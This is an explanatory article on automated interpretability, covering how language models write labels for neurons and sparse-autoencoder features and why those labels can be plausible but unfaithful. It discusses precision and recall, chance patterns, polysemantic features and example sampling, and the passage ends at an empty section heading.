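# Confabulation and plausibility bias in language-model explanations of neural features

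## How a language model labels a neural feature, and how a label can be wrong

Automated interpretability methods use one language model to describe what an internal part of another language model responds to. The description, called a label, is a short phrase such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Researchers turned to these methods because a language model has far too many internal parts for people to inspect by hand, and because they hope to find signs of bias or deception inside a model that its outputs would not show. Most labels read well, but some are wrong because they name a pattern that the part does not follow, or one that holds only for the texts that activate it most strongly.

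### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A neuron is one position in that list. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define a neuron more strictly as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward network (the block that transforms each token's numbers separately), and say that it fires on a token when its value for that token is positive.

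Anyone with access to the model can list the texts on which a neuron fires. Summarizing that list in a phrase is harder, because many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper also gives a toy calculation showing why training might produce such a neuron. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and meets four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the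 average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7, even though the neuron now responds to two unrelated things.

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the list of activations for one token, each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction on this token, and b is a constant. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total size of the strengths, which pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. Each direction, together with its strength on every token, is a feature. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into as many as 131,072 in others. They found the features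 much easier to interpret than the neurons, though they suspected that some polysemanticity remained among the weaker activations.

Labelling requires only an activation value for each token, so it works the same way for neurons and SAE features. "Feature" here means either one.

### The three steps of labelling

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) set the pattern that most later work follows. Its subject model, the model whose parts the researchers wanted to explain, was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, 307,200 in all. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the process to try other prompts, and it describes what happens to each neuron.

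1. **Collect activating examples.** The researchers run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the subject model and record the neuron's value on every token. They keep the five excerpts that contain the highest single values.
2. **Write a label.** They give those five excerpts to a second language model, the explainer, as a long list with one token per line and the neuron's value beside it. A few worked examples come first. The explainer, GPT-4 in this case, completes the prompt with a short description.
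3. **Score the label.** A third model, the scorer (GPT-4 again), receives the label and some text without the values, and predicts the neuron's value on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values.

In the middle step, the explainer receives only 320 of the 3.84 million tokens in the excerpts. The researchers picked those tokens because the neuron fired strongly nearby. The explainer has to infer a general rule from them, and by default its input includes no text chosen to disprove the rule.

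OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were not very interesting and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of neurons with labels scoring at least 0.8 as about 1,700. On either count, fewer than 0.6% of the neurons received a label that scored highly by the process's own measure.

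### From neurons to millions of features

Researchers applied the same three steps to SAEs almost unchanged, and the number of features grew quickly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for labelling features at that scale. They record each feature's values over 10 million tokens and show the explainer 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. One of their features fires in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer's label for it describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

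Labelling has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, priced the labelling of 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, against roughly $200,000 for earlier methods, and Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 for a million labels. Newer OpenAI models have also used the original prompt to label SAE features of Google's Gemma-2B. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features and their labels, lists these on its *oai_token-act-pair* page. The basic procedure was still standard in November 2026. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took 200 features per SAE, had two language models each write one-sentence labels from activating examples, and had each model test the other's labels by predicting where the feature fires. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) complain that the field still explains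 features mainly by observing them from outside, which they blame for superficial labels.

Checking labels by hand is still slow. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that studies typically inspect around a hundred features by hand. They also timed three experts who compared labels with activating examples, and the experts averaged between 45 and 56 seconds per feature. At 45 seconds each, one person would need over 200 hours to check a small SAE with 16,384 features, and about a century of full-time work to check 16 million features. Almost all labels are therefore published without anyone comparing them with their data.

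Some Neuronpedia entries suggest that nobody read the label. The published label for unit 1950 in the first layer of GPT-2 small begins "There is not enough information provided to determine the behavior of neuron 4". The number 4 has no connection with unit 1950 and presumably comes from the prompt. Unit 2771 in the same layer has a similar label, and neither entry shows a score. These failures do little harm because anyone who opens the page will notice them, but a fluent, specific label that is wrong is much harder to spot.

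### Precision and recall of a label

We can treat a label as a rule that sorts texts into those that should make the feature fire and those that should not. By Huang and colleagues' strict standard, a label is correct if the feature fires on all the texts that match it and on no others. Two fractions measure how far a label falls short of this standard.

Precision = (texts that match the label and make the feature fire) ÷ (texts that match the label)

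Recall = (texts that match the label and make the feature fire) ÷ (texts that make the feature fire)

In the standard example, Leo Gao of the OpenAI project found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and noticed that the explainer's labels were too broad. EleutherAI uses a close variant, a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In an invented collection of texts, "stop" appears 1,000 times, including 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "won't". The feature fires on those 100 occurrences and nowhere else.

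| Label | Texts that match | Of these, texts where the feature fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

A reader can catch the narrow label's error more easily than the broad label's. Someone who checks the narrow label against a fair sample of activating examples will soon find "won't stop", which the label doesn't cover. The broad label passes the same check every time, because every activating example contains the word "stop". Its error shows up in texts such as "the bus stop", which match the label but do not activate the feature, and a person who looks only at activating examples never sees those texts. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a label as a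 hypothesis to be tested on both fresh activating texts and hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

Gao and colleagues call the result of skipping such tests an "illusion" of interpretability, and expect it to get worse as SAEs grow, since larger SAEs have more specific features. A feature for one idiom leaves more room for an overly broad label than a feature for a whole topic. Measuring the precision of English labels with GPT-4 as the scorer took so much compute that they used a less demanding method, which describes each feature by short word patterns. Precision and recall can differ widely even in this simpler format. One feature's description has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it is almost always right where it applies but misses nearly half of the cases.

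Both fractions depend on which texts the tester includes and how the tester reads the label. In the invented example, a collection full of bus timetables would lower the precision of "the word stop" even further. Huang and colleagues point out that English speakers disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, so two careful testers could score the same label differently.

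### Plausible labels and faithful labels

A label is plausible if it sounds like a reasonable account of the examples, and faithful if it matches what the feature does, both on texts that make it fire and on texts that don't. Some researchers instead reserve "faithful" for labels that correctly predict how changing the feature changes the model's output. Feldhus and Kopf report that explanations written by language models are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Huang and colleagues warn of explanations that people adopt because they are intuitive and appealing, and found that even the top-scoring GPT-2 labels are often unfaithful.

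The experiments of Lee and colleagues suggest that informed readers can be satisfied with labels that predict a neuron's activations poorly, even when they can see those activations. Five of the researchers rated GPT-4's labels for neurons that had already passed a modest score threshold, while looking at the neurons' activations. The average rating was between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5 for nearly every prompt they tried. When a scorer used GPT-4's labels for neurons from the same pool to predict activations, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged only about 0.22. Ratings and correlations can't be compared directly, and the correlation may have been low partly because the scorer was GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

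In neuropsychology, "confabulation" describes patients with certain brain lesions who give coherent, confident and false explanations of their own behaviour without lying (*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, 2026). The term fits feature labels fairly well, because a label can also be coherent but unsupported by the feature's behaviour, and the term doesn't imply an intent to deceive. Plausibility bias is the wider tendency behind confabulation, in which explainers, scorers and human readers favour the label that reads well over the one that fits the data.

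### Three faults that look alike on the page

A bad label can come about in three quite different ways, and the wording seldom gives away which one has occurred.

A label may name a pattern that is absent from the feature's activating examples. Kim and colleagues describe an expert who could find no common thread in one feature's examples and then tried a phrase from the machine-written labels, "careful examination of records". Several examples did not fit the phrase, so the expert rejected the labels. A reader who had started with the phrase might well have accepted it without checking further. Experts can also reject a label wrongly. Another expert looked for the pattern "missing" in a different feature, found few matches and marked the labels as faulty, but later recognised the idea in paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision.

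In other cases the pattern is real but the label gives it the wrong scope, as with "stop". In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt". The label seemed to fit because the strongly activating texts contained the word "belt". But new sentences that a language model wrote from the label alone did not reliably activate the feature. A label can also miss an exception. Kim and colleagues show a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. This exception is hard to guess from the first feature's examples, and an expert noticed it only when reading the two features side by side.

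Finally, some features may not fit any short label. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that reacts strongly to the word "each" and also to many unrelated words. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe responds to Korean text, citations, dialogue and HTTP requests. The label "Korean text" would be correct but incomplete, while a phrase vague enough to cover all four would exclude almost nothing. OpenAI suggests that a neuron might also respond to a single concept for which people have no word. Paulo and colleagues expect that some features have no simple description, and say that a sound process should then return a label with a poor score.

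Untidy features may be very common. The three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues each sorted all 16,384 features of one SAE, trained on Gemma-2-9B, using software that extended their judgements. They classed 45 to 51% of the features as well explained and 43 to 46% as noisy, meaning that the feature fires on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. These figures are rough. Each expert gave a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features, and 18 to 24% of those were noisy. The hand-sorted features aren't a random sample either, because the software picked many of them for being hard to classify. The software's extended judgements also agreed poorly with a reference set that the researchers made later. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by automatic scores alone, 58% of the noisy features in the reference set were wrongly classed as well explained.

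Precision and recall separate some of these cases. A label for an absent pattern tends to score low on both, while an overly broad one keeps its recall but loses precision. But "stop after don't" and "Korean text" both have high precision and low recall, even though adding "or won't" would fix the first label and no short change would fix the second. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the activating texts that the label misses share anything with the ones it covers. Kim and colleagues advise improving the prompt where the explainer overlooked a pattern, and retraining the SAE where the feature has no pattern, since rewording the label wouldn't help.

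## Why an explainer finds a pattern in noisy or mixed examples

Features with no clear pattern receive labels too. The SAE that Kim and colleagues studied has three machine-written labels for each of its 16,384 features, although their experts classed nearly half of the features as noisy. Some of those features may really be mixed, and Kim and colleagues note that polysemantic features may deserve their own category. Whether the examples are noisy or mixed, a language model can nearly always write something coherent about them, because the texts in any short list, even a random one, have something in common.

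### How many descriptions fit by chance

Suppose that an explainer can choose among H descriptions, and that each one fits a random text with probability p. A given description then fits all of n random texts with probability pⁿ, so the expected number of descriptions that fit every text is

H × pⁿ

If an explainer can choose from a million descriptions, each with a 30% chance of fitting a random text, about six will fit all of ten random texts. Any of those six would describe the examples correctly but have only a 30% chance of fitting an eleventh text. With 40 random texts, the expected number of descriptions that fit them all falls to practically zero. Adding examples is much less effective at ruling out vaguer descriptions. If each description has an 80% chance of fitting a random text, about 130 of the million still fit all 40.

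That calculation assumes a description must fit every example, but an explainer can write "often" or "usually" and ignore a few examples that don't fit. The table shows how many of a million descriptions would fit by chance, with and without exceptions.

| Share of random texts each description fits | Fit all 10 | Fit at least 8 of 10 | Fit all 40 | Fit at least 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 1,600 | almost none | almost none |
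| 50% | 980 | 55,000 | almost none | 90 |
| 80% | 107,000 | 680,000 | 130 | 590,000 |

With 40 examples, allowing exceptions makes little difference for narrow descriptions, but some descriptions that fit half of all texts are no longer ruled out. The test becomes almost useless for the vaguest descriptions, since one that fits 80% of texts will fit 32 of the 40 examples on average.

The figure of a million is a guess, because nobody has counted the descriptions an explainer could give, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Even a trillion descriptions would include practically none that fit all 40 texts if p were 0.3, while ten thousand would still include about one if p were 0.8.

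The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent, meaning that a description that fits one text is no more likely to fit the next. Real examples often aren't independent, because several may come from the same website or document, and a description that fits one will tend to fit the others. If 40 examples came from ten documents, and all the excerpts from each document were alike, they would rule out no more chance fits than ten examples would. Descriptions also overlap, as "cities" and "place names" do. Overlap doesn't change the average number of chance fits, but it makes them tend to occur together, so some sets of texts have many and others have none.

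When a feature has a real pattern, the correct label fits its examples, but the accidental labels fit them just as well. Texts that do not activate the feature, such as "the bus stop" in the earlier example, are most useful for ruling out vague labels. A description that fits 80% of random texts has about a one in ten million chance of fitting none of ten such texts, so ten would almost certainly rule out all 130 vague labels above. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer no such texts.

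Their experiments give a rough check on the arithmetic. They varied the number of examples given to the explainer and graded the labels by detection, in which a scorer uses a label to predict which texts activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5. The median score was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. If ten examples had often shared a narrow pattern by accident, we might expect a larger gain from the next thirty. The small gain could mean that most of these features had patterns clear enough to find from ten examples, or that the extra examples mainly replaced narrow wrong labels with vague ones.

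A better explainer may not help much either. Labels that people wrote for 100 features had a median detection score of 0.74, the same as labels from the standard explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, scored 0.75. People's labels did somewhat better when the scorer had to predict each token's activation. Still, the similar detection scores suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the examples, which leave both people and language models with too many possible labels.

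### Umbrella labels for mixed examples

A polysemantic feature might have 40 examples, 20 about sport and 20 about families. No narrow description covers them all. The explainer can describe one group and ignore the other, list both, or use a category broad enough to include both, such as "nouns relating to groups of people". The broad category reads like a single concept, so a reader who sees only the label cannot tell that the feature has two.

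Paulo and colleagues published eight labels, not selected for quality, for features that were active on four words of a random sentence from their data. Several look like the result of merging mixed examples. One begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and adds that these often relate to identity, community or competition. Another covers "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which includes nearly every noun in English, and then adds names, organisations, presentations and resources.

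Both labels scored poorly. The one about sports received 0.70 for detection and 0.57 for fuzzing, a similar test in which the scorer judges whether the highlighted words activate the feature. The one about nouns in general received 0.68 and 0.56. In the same set, a label for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 and 0.88. Some broad labels also score higher. One for pronouns of every person and number received 0.90 and 0.70. Paulo and colleagues don't say whether any of these features is polysemantic, so the wording is only a hint that the explainer merged unrelated patterns. The features could also be noisy, or follow a pattern that the explainer missed.

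In another example, an explainer missed a pattern in the same way. When it saw only a feature's strongest examples, it wrote a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on both tests. When it saw examples from the feature's whole activation range, it wrote about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". That label scored 0.54 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing. Almost any English sentence contains such words, so the label fits the examples but gives no information about the feature.

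Listing several topics is often more accurate than merging them, but it also makes chance fits much more likely. If three unrelated topics each fit 30% of random texts, a label that joins them with "or" fits 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A million topics can form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three. We would expect around eight billion of these groups to fit all of 40 random texts, but none of the million topics to do so alone.

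A label that lists different things can still be accurate. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label covers buffers, zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This label scored 0.93 for detection, while a narrower label about buffers scored 0.74. The listed words suggest that the feature may respond mainly to the letters "buff". If so, the explainer added the concept of "spatial or temporal separation", which the label offers for half of the words.

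A feature that responds to several unrelated patterns can also appear to have a single meaning. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sorted that neuron's examples into groups of similar texts and had a language model label each group. The labels included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Their method always makes five groups, so different labels alone don't prove that a neuron has several meanings. But for another feature, almost all of the five labels mentioned units of time, so the method can also produce similar labels for every group.

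One of the researchers labelled the groups for six features by hand, without seeing the language model's labels. The researcher often named an obvious concept alone, while the model was wordier and tended to add context, which gives the reader more ways to see a match. The comparison is very small, but the labels above show the same habit in their trailing clauses about identity or competition.

Vague labels also fit many features at once. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed labels that experts had written for 722 features in two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 of the features shared the label "plural nouns". That label may be correct for all 101. McCann calculates that knowing a feature's label still leaves the equivalent of about seven candidates. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap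 at least as much but did not test any. The expert labels average only three words, while the machine-written labels from Paulo and colleagues often run to 20 or more, so exact duplicates may be rarer among machine-written labels even where the meanings overlap.

### Illusory patterns in other tasks

The arithmetic explains why accidental patterns occur, but it doesn't show that language models favour them. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency with tasks adapted from psychology. They did not test feature labelling, so their results apply to explainers only by analogy. They recruited 100 people for each of three tasks and collected 100 answers per task from each of nine language models.

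In the community task, participants read 39 statements about how animals in two groups behaved, then chose a teammate from one of the groups. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. The investment task used the same design for two companies, with 16 positive and 8 negative statements about one and 8 and 4 about the other. In the conspiracy task, participants read two stories about events that might or might not be connected. In one, a coworker and a boss exchange an unusual number of emails the day before the boss turns the participant down for promotion. Participants rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

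| Task and measure | Neutral answer | People | Average of nine models | Models with no significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community: chose the smaller group | 50% | 46% | 15% | none |
| Investment: chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | GPT-5.2, Llama-8B-IT, Gemma-2-9b-IT |
| Conspiracy: average rating | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |

The models' answers were further from neutral than people's on all three tasks, though not uniformly. Gemma chose the smaller company 66% of the time, the opposite of the predicted effect. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.2 rated the conspiracy stories 6.24 on average, compared with 4.44 for the much older GPT-3.5.

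But choosing the larger group may not be a mistake. Someone who starts with no opinion about either group and updates by Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count, would estimate the share of good deeds at 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger group and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller. That tiny difference would be enough to make them choose the larger group every time they were forced to pick.

A further experiment by Mai and colleagues partly answers this objection. They made the larger group slightly worse, with 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones against 9 and 4, so that Laplace's rule favoured the smaller group by 66.7% to 65.4%. The four models in this experiment still chose the smaller group only 22 to 35% of the time. In the matching version of the investment task, three of the four again leaned significantly towards the larger company. Simple updating can't explain these choices, though a very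 cautious chooser might still prefer the group with more evidence. When the two groups had equal numbers of statements and equal proportions, most of the choices were fairly even, so the amount of evidence seems to have swayed the models.

The neutral answer in the conspiracy task is debatable too, because a reader may reasonably assume that a story mentions the emails for a reason. The four models did respond to evidence, and their average ratings fell to about 2.6 in versions where the order of events counted against a connection. They did worse on the ambiguous versions, where they tended to treat a suggestive coincidence as a likely link. An explainer with a mixed set of examples is in a similar position, because a few examples will usually suggest a theme and none will contradict it outright.

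Mai and colleagues also lowered three open models' conspiracy ratings by 17 to 26% by telling them to consider alternative explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and acknowledge uncertainty. But every task required a choice or a number, and the researchers discarded non-committal answers, so the study can't show how often a language model would say there is no pattern if it had that option.

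### How often explainers decline to name a pattern

Explainers occasionally decline to name a pattern, as the "not enough information" labels on Neuronpedia show, but how often they do this with meaningless examples is unknown. A brief literature search found no experiment that gives an explainer random or shuffled examples and counts how often it declines.

Kopf and colleagues came closest to testing this when they checked their own method. For 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL, they replaced the strongly activating texts with random sentences, shuffled the highlights that mark the important words, and sorted the sentences into random groups. They then had the explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, label each group. They reasoned that Gemini should be unable to write a coherent description that fit a whole group.

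Kopf and colleagues tested the labels by having a language model write new texts to match each one and measuring how strongly the neuron responded. A label's score is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to one of these texts than to an ordinary text, so a useless label should score about 0.5. Labels from the real examples averaged 0.65, and labels from the random sentences averaged 0.54. The best of each neuron's five labels scored 0.85 with real examples and 0.68 with random sentences. The 0.68 is probably due in part to luck, since the best of five useless labels will usually score above 0.5.

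These results show that testing can separate labels based on real examples from labels based on random ones, at least on average. But Kopf and colleagues do not report how often Gemini invented a confident theme for the random examples and how often it answered that they had nothing in common. Either response would lower the scores. Tests on SAEs with random weights, including one by Paulo and colleagues, also give scores but not how often the explainer said there was no pattern.

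Some researchers allow for features or groups of labels with no clear description. Kopf and colleagues' formal definition allows a feature to have no description, although in practice their method requests five for each. In a separate part of their study, they had Gemini summarise groups of finished labels and entered "N/A" where it produced no concise summary. Mai and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort SAE features into categories, and they instructed both the model and the human experts to choose "Uncategorized" if the evidence supported no single interpretation. One of Paulo and colleagues' scoring methods compares each label with the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences", which would correctly describe a random set. But they instruct their explainer to find a pattern, as many others do, and don't offer it that phrase as an answer.

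A useful experiment should count refusals on features with clear patterns as well as on random examples, because an explainer that always declined would score perfectly on the random ones. Suppose that 45 of every 100 features are noisy, roughly the share that Kim and colleagues' experts reported. If the explainer never declines, 45% of its labels describe noisy features. If it declines on two-thirds of the noisy features and a fifth of the others, it labels 15 noisy features and 44 good ones. The noisy share falls to about 25%, but 11 good features go unlabeled. These refusal rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

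## How the choice of examples changes the label

An explainer typically reads 5 to 50 of the texts that activate a feature, though a common feature may have thousands. Researchers first choose a corpus to search, decide whether to take the strongest activations or a wider sample, and cut each text down to a short snippet. Any of these choices can produce examples that share a pattern missing from the feature's other activating texts, so the explainer can describe its examples accurately and still write the wrong label.

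### The same neuron in different corpora

People who interpreted neurons by hand ran into this problem first. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early language model by reading the sentences that activated its neurons most strongly. They used 624,712 sentences from a set of Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a set of online novels.

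The top sentences for neuron 221 in the final layer followed different patterns in different corpora. In the Quora corpus, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of coats and cases. Anyone who had searched only one corpus would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

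Other neurons behaved similarly. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences 80% of the time, but the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. The annotators also read sets of ten random sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the corpora. These were large enough that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's activations. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of a neuron's activations on its top ten sentences did not overlap, so every top sentence in one corpus activated the neuron less than every top sentence in the other. Similar sentences also produce similar activations in BERT, so a neuron's top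 ten sentences may come from one small cluster and share a topic that the neuron does not track.

That study covered neurons rather than SAE features, and each of its corpora was narrow. Researchers now usually search broad mixtures of text, and the choice between two such mixtures seems to matter less. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.76 with examples from the Pile and 0.74 with examples from RedPajama, both large public mixtures. The choice had more effect on which features they could label. In one large SAE, 15% of the features never fired on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, compared with only 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

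Averages can also hide changes in individual features. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored the same SAE features separately on the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. For a small model, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Yet the ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on general web text no more than expected by chance. The test texts changed along with the labels, so this experiment can't show which caused the change in rankings.

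### Strong activations or the whole range

Suppose that a feature activates on 10,000 texts and the explainer will read 40. Researchers usually choose the 40 in one of three ways.

- **Strongest activations:** they take the 40 texts with the highest values, which are the top 0.4%.
- **Random draw:** they give every activating text the same chance, however weak its activation.
- **Equal numbers from each decile:** they sort the texts by strength, cut them into ten groups of 1,000 and take four from each group.

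A random draw of 40 texts also contains four from each decile on average, and differs from decile sampling only in that the number from each decile varies by chance. It has about a 1.5% chance of missing the strongest decile. With ten texts, that chance rises to 35%, so decile sampling is most useful when the explainer reads few texts.

OpenAI's original process used the five excerpts with the strongest activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues instead sampled excerpts from different intervals of the activation range. EleutherAI reports that they used 49 examples per feature.

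Paulo and colleagues compared all three methods on more than 500 features, with 40 examples for each label. They scored each label on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. Besides fuzzing and detection, they computed an embedding score, which uses a small model to measure whether activating texts resemble the label more closely than other texts. The table gives the median scores.

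| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random draw | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels generated from the strongest examples were the best at rejecting non-activating texts, but they missed more of the activating ones. All the labels became less accurate as activations got weaker, and those from the strongest examples lost the most accuracy. Strong examples therefore tend to give a label higher precision and lower recall.

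Scores differ much less between methods than between features. The middle half of the features had detection scores from 0.62 to 0.82 with the strongest examples, and from 0.64 to 0.85 with decile sampling. The test also favours the wider samples, because its activating texts come equally from every decile. EleutherAI, which had found the same advantage in GPT-2 a year earlier, said that scores should rise when the examples and the test texts come from the same distribution. If the test had used only strong activations, the top-example labels would not have scored lower.

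Half of the test texts were non-activating, but most features are inactive on more than 99.9% of ordinary text. Rejecting non-activating texts, where the top-example labels did best, therefore counts for less in this test than it would in practice.

### The buffer and food features

Two features that Paulo and colleagues describe in detail show how much the choice can matter in a single case.

The first is the "buffer" feature from the previous section. The explainer wrote the narrow label, which covers only buffers, from the strongest examples. It wrote the wider label, which adds "buff" and "Buffy", from examples across the whole range. The wider label scored higher on both detection (0.93 versus 0.74) and fuzzing (0.95 versus 0.80).

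The narrow label's detection score of 0.74 on 200 texts means 52 mistakes. If it matched none of the non-activating texts, which is plausible for such a specific label, it missed 52 of the 100 activating texts. The wider label led to 14 mistakes. Someone who compared the narrow label with the examples it was based on would probably have found nothing wrong.

For the food feature from the previous section, by contrast, the label based on its strongest examples scored higher for detection (0.89) than the empty grammatical label based on the whole range (0.54).

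The scores suggest that the weaker activations also involved food. A detection score of 0.89 means 22 mistakes in 200 texts. Even if all 22 were on activating texts, the scorer matched the food label to 78 of the 100 activating texts, which came equally from every decile. A random draw of 40 should therefore have included about 31 texts that fit the label. The explainer seems to have overlooked a pattern that most of its examples shared. Perhaps food was incidental in the weaker examples, so the explainer missed it but the scorer, which had the label, could easily recognise it.

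Either way of choosing examples can mislead, because researchers can't know in advance which kind of feature they have. The strongest examples may show only half of what a feature responds to. A wider sample can include so many weaker examples that a clear pattern is hard to see, and the resulting vague label may look like an accurate description of a dull grammatical feature. Paulo and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate the failures, so the cases can't tell us how common each one is. But wider sampling lowered the detection score on the food feature by 0.35, while raising the median score by only 0.02.

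One remedy is to write a label from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores better, which would have picked the right label both times. The main added expense would be grading, since the researchers estimate that a million labels cost about $200 to write and nearly $6,000 to grade by detection.

### Whether weak activations matter

A narrow label is a serious mistake only if the activations it leaves out are important. EleutherAI suggests that weak activations tend to be less related to the "true" feature the SAE found. If they are mostly noise, a label that ignores them loses little, and showing them to the explainer may make the label worse.

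Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue against ignoring the images that activate a neuron less strongly. They switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured how its accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, the only ones that one well-known labelling method uses, accounted for just 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. Each had about nine times the effect of an average image, but there were too few of them to add up to much. The top tenth of images by activation accounted for 31% of the effect, and the top half for 77%.

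Weaker activations could also follow a different pattern from the strongest ones. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high values and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based on the images that activate it most strongly would miss the animals, and a label for the whole range would have to list two unrelated things. The percentages probably don't apply to SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all tokens, but a feature's meaning could still change with activation strength.

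Results from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* seem to favour writing labels from strong activations. Labels written from the top 1% of a GPT-2 XL neuron's activations scored 0.65 on average, while those from the lowest quarter scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected of a useless label. The average score of each neuron's best label was 0.85 using the top 1% and 0.69 using the lowest quarter.

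This is weaker evidence than it looks. A GPT-2 neuron has some value on every token, even when it is not firing, so the lowest quarter probably includes many texts on which it does not fire at all. The score also measures how strongly the neuron responds to new texts written from the label, so an accurate description of what makes the neuron fire weakly would score badly.

The answer also depends on how people use the label. Someone who acts only when a feature fires strongly can rely on a label that fits only strong activations, as long as the label states that limit, but none of the labels quoted so far does.

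Some researchers now mix the two kinds of sample. EleutherAI tried 20 examples from a feature's top 200 together with 20 from the whole range. The explainers in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* read up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range, so up to half of them come from the strongest quarter. With a mixture, the explainer is more likely to see both the clearest form of a pattern and its exceptions, but it could still write a vague label to cover them all, as it did for the food feature.

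### How many examples, and which ones

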